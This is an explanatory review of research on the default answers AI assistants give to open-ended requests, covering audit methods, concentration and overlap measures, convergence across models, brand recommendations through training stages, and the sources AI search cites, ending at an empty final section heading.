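# What AI assistants choose when a request leaves the choice open, and how those choices add up

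## Open requests, default answers and how they are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions with written text, while a traditional search engine returns a page of links. Many of the questions people ask them have no single right answer, such as which running shoe to buy, what to read about a border dispute, or which database to use for a new app. These requests are underdetermined, meaning that their wording leaves several answers equally reasonable. The assistant still has to put one answer first, and it does so for many people. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of its conversations in a 2025 measurement cited by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and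 colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*.

For comparison, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested questions meant to have one right answer. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, they asked five AI search systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, and four of the five got every one right. The fifth was AI Overviews, the AI-written summary that Google shows on many of its results pages. It made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. The researchers meant the country, but the wording fitted the US state just as well, so even a question about capitals can be open.

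A default is the answer, source, product or framing that an assistant gives most often when the user has not specified one. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, apply this definition to logic puzzles with several correct solutions. They give a model each puzzle 32 times and call its most frequent valid solution the default. Identifying a default therefore requires repeating the request. A default can be strong, making up nine in ten answers, or only slightly more common than the alternatives.

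An assistant can't avoid having defaults, because every reply to an open request settles something the user left open. If a user asks for a shoe recommendation, naming one shoe makes the whole choice. A list of five still puts one shoe first and leaves others out, and a random pick depends on which shoes are in the pool. Even a clarifying question steers the user, since asking about budget puts price ahead of comfort, and such questions often include examples. In a sample reply from *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a test set for multi-turn conversations, the assistant responds to a vague question about an American fast food chain by asking which chain the user means. It offers In-N-Out Burger, Jack in the Box, Big Boy and Chipotle as options, but not McDonald's.

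In practice, many systems do not ask for clarification. Saparina and Lapata (2025) note in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that language models often choose one reading of an ambiguous request without saying so, and they train models to give several readings, with an answer to each. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. The agents generally failed to notice when a query lacked key information, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In shopping advice, by contrast, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that among replies naming a product, 82% of ChatGPT's, 94% of Gemini's and 97% of those from AI Overviews included a clarifying question. These questions accompanied a default answer and did not replace it.

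### From request to answer

An answer starts from model memory, meaning what a language model can say from training alone. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities, as Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, sets out:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Lowering it makes the most likely option even more likely. If two shoe brands are the only candidates and have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 79 and 21 percent at temperature 0.3. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before drawing one, so rare options can't be chosen at all. A modest imbalance in the training text can therefore become a large one in the answers. Further training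 on people's preferences also reduces variety, according to earlier work that Hou and Tang review.

The next choice is whether to search the web. Some systems always search, while others let the model decide, as Claude does from the prompt when it has Anthropic's web search tool. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o with optional search gave a median of zero links per query, while AI Overviews gave nine. Asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death just after he died, the GPT-4o system wrongly reported that he was alive. When a request is open, an answer from memory favours whatever was well known when training ended and cannot include a newer shoe or database. Google also decides whether to show an AI Overview at all. Google's *AI features and your website* describes them as designed for queries where they can add benefit, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could retrieve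 one for only 134 of 351 product searches.

If the system does search, it seldom searches for exactly what the user typed. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries. Google splits complex questions into parallel sub-queries, as one of its search engineers explained on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the rewritten queries from the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. They ran 80 questions 20 times each on two recent fast settings, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant, and no query they could observe matched the user's wording exactly. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs searched in English only, which strongly influences whose account of a dispute the user will read. A slower setting, GPT-5.4 Thinking, sent nearly 12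 queries per answer. In its later rounds of searching, more than half the queries were restricted to a named website, which means the model chose the outlet before looking for a page.

Retrieval then returns candidate pages, which depend on how the search index selects pages and on the contracts behind it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI has one with the publisher Axel Springer. The candidates also change from one run to the next. When Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times on GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages they saw for a question appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in 14 or more.

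OpenAI's programming interface returned about 37 pages per product question and cited about three, so a page can be easy to find and still never reach the reader. Outsiders cannot easily establish how the cited pages differ from the others. Jiang and colleagues found that cited pages tended to come with longer text extracts, but they warn that length may be a proxy for the type of source or its position in the results. A citation also does not prove that the page shaped the answer.

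Order and wording come last, and they determine how firm the default looks. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A single written answer also hides disagreement that a page of links would show. Kirsten and colleagues took questions that invite a yes, no or mixed reply and labelled each of Google's top ten results accordingly. All ten results agreed for only 16% of the questions, whereas each AI system gave a single verdict every time.

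### How an audit works

Researchers study defaults through audits, in which they send a system planned questions, usually many times, and measure the pattern in the answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) used a very simple design, with 96 prompts such as "Name a colour. Reply with one word only", each sent in a fresh conversation without added instructions. It collected up to eight answers per prompt from each of 105 models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stayed closer to real use by taking 117 product questions from public logs of chatbot conversations and keeping the original spelling. They sent each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to both companies' programming interfaces and to Google Search. Every website request ran in a logged-out session from a Dutch internet address.

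Requests have to be repeated because one answer shows little. For the yes-or-no questions of Kirsten and colleagues, between 9% and 27% of verdicts changed within five minutes, depending on the system, even with the temperature set to zero where the system allowed it. Lists change more. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* covers a study by the firm SparkToro, which found that the chance of ChatGPT or Google's AI search returning the same list of brands twice was under 1 in 100. This test is strict because a single swapped name makes a new list, so a brand could appear in every list even if no two lists matched.

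Consistent answers can also mislead, by making it look as if a task has only one solution. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed information from short programming tasks so that several different programs would satisfy each one. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and test set, all ten attempts still produced equivalent programs.

Repeating one prompt averages out only the randomness of sampling. Żatuchin distinguishes that randomness from variation due to phrasing, the model, and its version and date. He is affiliated with a company that sells a product built on his protocol. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about "running shoes" in general therefore needs to test paraphrases of the prompt and use a pilot to set the number of repeats. Running the same prompts with search on and off helps separate the effects of retrieval and memory.

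Researchers must also choose whether to test the app that people use or the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. APIs are cheaper to audit at scale and give more control, but they are a different system from the app. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, says the app may answer differently because of system instructions and memories of earlier chats. Wang and colleagues compared the two on nine standard tests. They used fresh browser sessions, turned memory off, disabled tools such as web search where they could, and sent each prompt to both within seconds. The API still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and changing its settings did not reliably close the gap.

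An assistant's app and API differ far more in the sources they cite than in their scores. On a test of social bias, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that the app and API shared only 4% of the pages they cited. In the product audit, ChatGPT's app and API shared 12.0% of the websites they displayed, but two runs of the app alone shared only 26.0%, so much of the difference, though not all of it, is ordinary variation between runs. Requesting answers in a machine-readable format, which researchers like to do for convenience, can also distort an API audit. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that this makes the answers less varied.

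### Measures of overlap and concentration

The shares in the last paragraph are Jaccard overlaps. For two sets A and B, the Jaccard overlap is the number of items in both divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two replies each name three shoes and share two, they name four different shoes in total, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The result depends on what counts as the same item. Jiang and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.29 between repeated runs of GPT-5.5 Instant when comparing exact pages and 0.40 when comparing websites.

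Concentration is a separate quantity, the extent to which a few items account for most of the answers. Suppose an auditor asks for a running shoe 100 times and gets brand A 60 times, B 20 times, and C and D 10 times each. Three measures of concentration are common. In the formulas below, p is an option's share of the answers written as a fraction, n is the number of options, and the Gini index orders the shares from smallest (i = 1) to largest (i = n).

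| Measure | Formula | 60/20/10/10 | Four equal shares | Always brand A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Σ (2i − n − 1) pᵢ / n | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) | Σ (100 pᵢ)² | 4,200 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Effective number | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 3.0 | 4 | 1 |

The HHI, which competition authorities use for market shares, adds up the squared percentages: 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. Squaring gives the leader most of the weight. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next answer is. Entropy here is about 1.09, which gives an effective number of e^1.09, or about 3.0, so the four brands offer about as much variety as three equally common ones would. Some authors, including Hou and Tang, derive an effective number from the squared shares instead, which gives 1/0.42, or about 2.4, for the same data. Effective numbers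 from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

The Gini index measures inequality among the options counted, so it changes when the auditor changes the list. If the shop stocks ten brands and the assistant names only four of them, the same 100 answers give a Gini of 0.40 when the auditor counts those four and 0.76 when the auditor counts all ten. The HHI and the effective number are the same either way. Small samples tend to miss rare answers, which makes a varied system look narrower than it is. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, deal with this by estimating how much of the full range each sample captured, then trimming the samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

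The HHI also depends on which assistants' answers are combined. If two assistants have equally many users, and one always names brand A while the other always names brand B, each has an HHI of 10,000, but the HHI across all their users is 5,000.

### The choice of baseline

An HHI of 4,200 can be judged high or low only against a baseline. The simplest baseline is equal shares, which suits interchangeable options such as the solutions to Hou and Tang's puzzles, all of which are correct. Even then, the comparison must allow for chance. With two solutions and 32 fair draws, the more frequent solution will take about 57% of the draws on average. Equal shares are a poor baseline for shoes, because some are better made or easier to find, and a sensible adviser would name those more often.

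Market share is a more realistic baseline for products. It can show whether an assistant recommends the leading brand at a higher rate than its share of the market. But sales reflect advertising and distribution as well as merit, so an assistant whose recommendations matched market share exactly would also reproduce those advantages. Expert judgement assesses quality directly, but it is expensive, and experts may well disagree when a request leaves the choice open.

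Conventional search is the baseline with the best evidence, but two studies that compare it with AI output reach different results. Wright and colleagues counted distinct factual claims on 155 topics and found the top 40 Google pages at least 18.7% more diverse than the output of GPT-5, the best of 27 models. Kirsten and colleagues counted broad concepts and found AI search about level with Google's first ten results, covering 71% to 78% of the concepts compared with Google's 78%. Claims are a much finer unit than concepts, which probably explains part of the gap. Wright and colleagues call their 40-page baseline weak because a real search could draw on many more pages. But it seems generous as a measure of what people read, since users rarely look past the first ten results and often stop at three.

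Whatever the baseline, concentration alone does not prove bias. If one shoe suits most people who give no further details, naming it 60% of the time may be good advice. To show bias, a researcher has to find that something irrelevant to the merits changes the choice. Hou and Tang could do this because their solutions were equally correct. In three models, reversing the order of the possible values in the prompt, and reordering the clues to match, raised the share of answers that gave the predicted solution by 42 to 49 percentage points. Showing harm also requires evidence of what users would otherwise have chosen and whether they end up worse off. A low score does not guarantee safety either. An assistant that gave one sound account of a dispute and three fabricated ones equally often would have an HHI of 2,500, the lowest possible with four options.

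## What models answer when nothing limits the choice

Defaults are easiest to study when a request gives no details and the model answers from memory. The prompt "Name a tree" has hundreds of correct answers, but in *The One-Word Census*, by Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech, oak made up 95% of the answers from 105 models built by more than twenty labs.

### One-word answers

In 28 of the census's 96 categories, models gave the same answer in at least 80% of replies. They chose hammer in 95% of replies for tools, rose in 92% for flowers and carrot in 92% for vegetables. The most common answer made up 58% of replies in the median category. That share was lowest for virtues, where honesty made up 23%. The prompt with the fewest limits was "Pick a word", and models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 replies (46%) and "apple", the next most common word, in 44.

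Some categories have an obvious leader in the real world, such as Everest for mountains, so a high share for that answer means little. Trees have no such leader, since oak isn't a better answer than maple. Models also don't simply repeat the most common word in ordinary text. Parikh checked the answers against a word-frequency list, and the leading answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. Drawing answers in proportion to word frequency would have produced the leading answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

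People have favourites too. For 20 categories, the census compared the models' answers with the first example each student gave in a survey from around 2004, which asked US undergraduates to list examples of each category. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of the students, but models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers. For countries, the students were more concentrated, with 66% naming the United States, while models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada. The comparison is rough, since the students were writing lists and the models were not. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

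To compare individual models, the census uses a score called surprisal. It measures how unlikely a model's answer is, judging by the answers of all the other models:

s(a) = −log₂[(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here count(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including the scored model's own. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would score infinity. Suppose the other models gave 100 answers for trees: 95 oaks, 4 maples and 1 pine. The scored model gives oak six times, maple once and willow once, so V is 4. Each oak scores −log₂(96/104), or 0.12 bits, while maple scores 4.38 and willow 6.70. The average over the eight answers is 1.47 bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models.

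Scores averaged over all categories ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. Models from the leading US labs averaged 1.54, while six models that hobbyists or small developers had tuned, often to take on a persona, averaged 2.50. The assistants that most people use are therefore among the most alike. Of 25 models that can work with or without written reasoning before the answer, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. A high score can also come from giving the same unusual answer every time. Claude Fable 5, for example, answered "gouda" in all eight runs when asked for a cheese.

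A second opinion from another assistant adds less than a user might expect. In the puzzle study by Hou and Tang, pairs of models shared a default on 63% to 81% of the symbolic puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 30%. When the researchers added clues that left only one solution, the models found it in 95% to 100% of attempts on average, including solutions they rarely gave without the clues. The narrow defaults therefore reflect a preference rather than an inability to find other solutions, which is why some methods can restore variety without retraining. Asking for a random choice does little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when asked to choose evenly.

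Asking for a single word could itself create some of the agreement. To test this, Parikh dropped the instruction and read the first answer in each longer reply. Oak's share held steady, and rose fell from 93% to 85%. Names changed more. When asked for a painter in one word, models said Picasso 59% of the time, but without the limit their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. A single answer also doesn't show what a model would have put second. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) collects ranked lists for this reason, and suggests that models may differ least in their top answer. But second choices may not vary much more. In the census, when models avoided ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard.

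### Longer answers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot logs. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 replies per model to each request. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared replies by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Within a single model, replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page.

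The paper's only baseline was replies to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is too low. Two metaphors for time share a topic, a length and a tone, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They therefore measured pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original paper's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

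Counting the ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of those they obtained from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison with human answers. The researchers used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different people, and sampled 23 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between replies from two different models and 0.857 between two replies from the same model. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque, in which some small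 models wrote incoherent text that makes replies look more varied than they are. Model replies were about four times as long as human ones, but cutting everything to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's repeated replies and the human answers. The researchers did not report the same check for different models, so the evidence that models resemble each other is weaker than the evidence that each model repeats itself.

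### Naming a brand and recommending one

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) applies the short-question method to brands, testing 102 models on 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Three versions of the question ask for a name and nothing else: "Name a running shoe brand", "Choose a running shoe brand" and "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" In a fourth version, the model answers the recommendation request freely, usually listing about four brands, and the user then asks which one it would pick. For running shoes, models name Nike but recommend and pick Brooks.

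| Question | Share of a model's answers that match the brand it usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the models' most common brand differs from the one they name |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Two-turn pick | 31% | 26 |

The models also agree on the replacement. The most common brand made up 76% of answers to the naming question and 60% to 69% of answers to the others. When asked to pick a brand rather than name one, the models switch from Chrome to Firefox, WhatsApp to Signal, Delta to Singapore Airlines and Walmart to Aldi. Parikh describes the picked brands as mostly niche and specialist. That fits Signal or Stumptown coffee, but the models also pick Apple for laptops, Sony for cameras and Hyundai for electric cars. At least one switch may reflect a different reading of the question. For credit cards, the models name Visa, which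 runs a payment network, and pick Chase, which issues cards.

The brand a model names first appeared in 83% of the recommendation lists. It came first in 60% of the lists that included it, but the model picked it from only 37% of them, little more than the 30% expected from a random draw. An audit that only asks models to name brands would therefore overstate how much their advice favours the best-known ones, although popularity bias in deployed search products needs separate evidence.

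The study found self-preference, an assistant's tendency to recommend its maker's products, only when models were asked to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers to that request, while models from other labs named it in 15%. Google's models, for example, recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did.

Access to the web does not necessarily change these answers. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a web search tool and put the two-turn question to it in all 42 categories. The model never searched. It moved away from the usual named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models do, and kept the usual brand in 14 of the remaining 16. This is one model in one set of runs, and it cannot stand in for products that always search. But it does show that a search button is no guarantee that a recommendation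 rests on current information. (Claude helped to run both of Parikh's studies and to write them up, and several Claude models are among the subjects.)

Real shoppers usually give more detail than these prompts, which don't mention a budget, an injury or how far the person runs. Any of those could change the best answer. The exact wording of the recommendation question matters less. Two rewordings, tested on 14 models, left the leading brand unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories, but dropping the instruction to reply with only a name had a larger effect, changing the leading recommendation in 31% of categories. Asked directly which brand they would pick, without that instruction, models named no brand in 58% of replies, so some of the single answers exist only because the prompt required one.

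### Training stages and shared answers

Language models go through several stages of training, and researchers disagree about which stage makes their answers so alike. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example requests with suitable answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Many developers finish with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as maths problems. Comparing the stages requires a saved copy of the model from each one. Few developers publish these, so most of the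 evidence comes from the OLMo and Tulu models of the Allen Institute for AI.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the sameness to pretraining. Replies from Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 were already very similar after SFT, and the later stages added little. To test whether SFT had caused this, the researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The model developed clear favourites for four of the five topics tested, although the added metaphors contained none of those topics or favourites. In another run, the researchers added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, but the model's most common metaphor for time was still a river, at 48%.

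Base models also converged when the prompt imitated an assistant by starting with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly chose a thief. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a default but cannot introduce one. Their results only partly support the claim that SFT cannot introduce a default, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model.

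Studies of simpler choices support the first part. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked models for random numbers using 100 different phrasings. The numbers that base models gave most often depended heavily on the phrasing. After SFT, the models gave nearly the same mix of answers to every phrasing, and that mix closely matched one that the base model had already produced for some phrasing. Preference optimization then concentrated the answers further. *The One-Word Census* found that base models already ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after SFT, then only to 2.15 by the end of training, though part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

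The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, by contrast, never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and later training reduced it to 2%. The SFT data includes a simulated tool that supplies random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. This is only a correlation, but there is more direct evidence from fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Enough repetition after pretraining can evidently create a default, or at least make a weak one dominant.

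Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, attribute the loss of variety more to the training data than to the training method. They compared three versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks and measured how much of the base model's variety in meaning each version lost. The Think version, whose SFT examples came from two other models, lost 62% at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The Instruct version, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct training starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. On one coding test, only 38% of the decline was a loss of variety among correct answers, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

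*The Alignment Tax* (2026) names DPO as the main cause of the narrowing. It compares the base, SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. All ten answers fell into one group of similar replies on 0 questions for the base model, 3 (1.5%) after SFT and 8 (4.0%) after DPO. But the two stages reduced the average number of distinct groups per question about equally, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after DPO.

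These results conflict less than their headline claims. Fortier and colleagues compared full replies only from SFT onwards, because base models seldom produce usable ones, so their comparison cannot show how much SFT itself removed. Their evidence for the role of pretraining comes from short metaphors. The measured losses differ between training recipes, and no single stage accounts for all of them. The base model's preferences seem to be the best guide to which answer will be most common, but developers still affect how common it is through the examples they choose.

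### How the recommended brand changes during training

The switch from Nike to Brooks is a separate matter from any loss of variety, because a model can change its favourite without becoming less varied. Parikh found that pretraining already links some brands to advice. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox 13 times out of 20, but it completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome 10 times.

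To track the choice through training, the study gave every version of a model the same list of three brands and asked which one it would pick. It started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured each brand's probability in both list orders to cancel position bias. The table gives the probability of choosing the brand the 102 models usually pick over the one they usually name, for the 26 categories where the two differ.

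| Model | Base | After SFT | Change at DPO, in percentage points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

SFT changes little here, and the shift appears during preference optimization (DPO). But when OLMo 3 7B wrote out its picks, the new brand's share barely moved at DPO, from 34% to 36%, and reached 42% only after reinforcement learning, so a user of that model would have seen the change one stage later than the probabilities suggest. All three models also come from the same lab and share much of their training recipe.

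The preference data contains almost no examples that could teach these choices directly. Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The better answer recommended the usually picked brand 3 times, and the worse answer once. Similar shifts occur for things that aren't brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The model seems to have learned a general idea of a good choice and applied it to subjects that the preference data barely covers.

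That general idea may be a preference for familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human raters favour answers a base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This bias would help explain why preference training narrows answers. It does not explain the Brooks result, because in all three models DPO tended to raise the probability of brands that were less likely under the base model.

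Parikh suspects that models pick up brand preferences from the AI models that judge which answer in a pair is better. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data, so Parikh looked at categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand than Tulu's base model does. DPO moved Tulu's pick toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14, though Parikh had to use a newer GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. A similar test on the two OLMo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the presumed teacher, gave changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. But OLMo's preference data has no single judge, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

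Judge models could plausibly have this effect, since they must rank answers even when people see little difference between them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that automated scores correlated less well with the average human rating among replies of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, because any two sets of scores correlate less when there is little difference to detect. A direct test would have two judges that favour different brands label the same pairs of answers, then train one model on each set of labels.

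## Which sources AI search cites

When an assistant searches the web before answering, it chooses sources as well as products and words. Someone who asks for the most reliable smartphone gets links the assistant chose, and many others who ask get similar ones. Researchers disagree about whether such links give a broader or narrower view of the web than Google's ordinary results, partly because they measure different things. An AI search system can cite few of the pages Google returns, link to less popular sites and give fewer sources per answer, yet still take a large share of its citations from a few outlets.

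### Overlap with Google's results

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ordinary results with the sources that two of Google's AI products cite. In December 2025 they sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search turned on. From Google Search they recorded the ordinary first page and any AI Overview above it. Google showed an AI Overview for 51.5% of the queries that came from a log of real searches. Shopping queries produced an overview 17.4% of the time when they were product keywords and 92% of the time when they were questions about the same kinds of products.

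Google's first page, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources for 7,439 queries. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.18 between AI Overviews and the first page, 0.16 between Gemini and the first page, and only 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three. Each list held about nine pages, so an overlap of 0.18 means two lists shared fewer than three pages. Overlaps were lowest for shopping keywords, at 0.08 between AI Overviews and the first page.

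Chance explains some, but not most, of this gap. When the researchers ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the overlap between the two runs was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also affected AI Overviews more than Google Search. Rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of each list, fell from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 for edited ones in AI Overviews, and from 0.86 to 0.74 in Google Search. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the sources overlapped by 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary results.

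Conventional search engines can also have little overlap with Google. Grossman and colleagues found a rank-biased overlap of 0.14 between Google and Bing, lower than the 0.23 between Google and its AI Overviews. Any two search systems seem to return mostly different pages. The difference matters more now because Google puts the AI Overview above its own results, whereas few people ever used Bing.

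For product rankings the overlap is lower still. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) used 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", built from 100 templates and ten consumer topics. It compared whole websites, which match more easily than single pages, but the average overlap with Google's top ten still ranged from only 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity, an AI search company. For at least half of the requests, GPT-4o cited none of the sites in Google's list. The Jaccard measure exaggerates the difference when an assistant cites few sites. An assistant that named three sites, all among Google's ten, would score only 30%.

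Some of the unfamiliar sites are further down Google's list. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites in AI Overviews were missing from Google's first ten results, but only 27% were missing from the first hundred. About half of the sites missing from the first ten therefore ranked between 11th and 100th.

### Which kinds of sites gain

Grossman and colleagues measured websites' popularity with Tranco, a public ranking. Google's first result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. Across all the sources in each list, the gap between Google and AI Overviews shrank to 1.3 percentage points, so the two differed more in which sources came first than in the overall mix. The order matters because Google displays only three of an overview's sources until the reader expands the list.

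In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, the sites in AI Overviews were less popular than those in ordinary results, but 85% were still among the million most popular, against 89% for ordinary results. The difference also varies by product. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search systems, Google and Bing. The median popularity rank of the cited sites was practically the same for ChatGPT (713) and Google (746), but about 3,800 for Gemini and 3,900 for Microsoft's Copilot.

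For the same query, AI Overviews and Gemini were both less likely than Google Search to cite government and educational institutions, according to Grossman and colleagues. AI Overviews cited YouTube and Google's own pages more often than Search did, and Gemini also cited YouTube more often, but by a smaller margin. This resembles self-preference, but the study can't establish a motive. Google may have tuned its system to favour its own sites, or videos may suit the questions that trigger an overview.

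For shopping queries, AI search cites user opinions less often than Google does. Chen and colleagues classified the sources for 300 consumer-electronics queries. Social media and forums made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, while independent media and review sites made up 41%, 57% and 65%. But when the query suggested that the user was ready to buy, 52% to 68% of each AI system's sources were manufacturers' and shops' own sites. The AI systems also cited newer pages. For cars, the median age was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google, although the researchers could find a date on only 44% of Google's car pages.

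The differences in reliability were smaller. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for, and looked up credibility ratings for the sources, about half of which had one. Sites with a medium or low rating made up 10.6% of the rated sources in Google Search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The bigger change was in presentation. On 1,000 debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these answers gave both sides further down, but a reader who stops at the first line gets a verdict before seeing any source.

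### Sources per answer and concentration across answers

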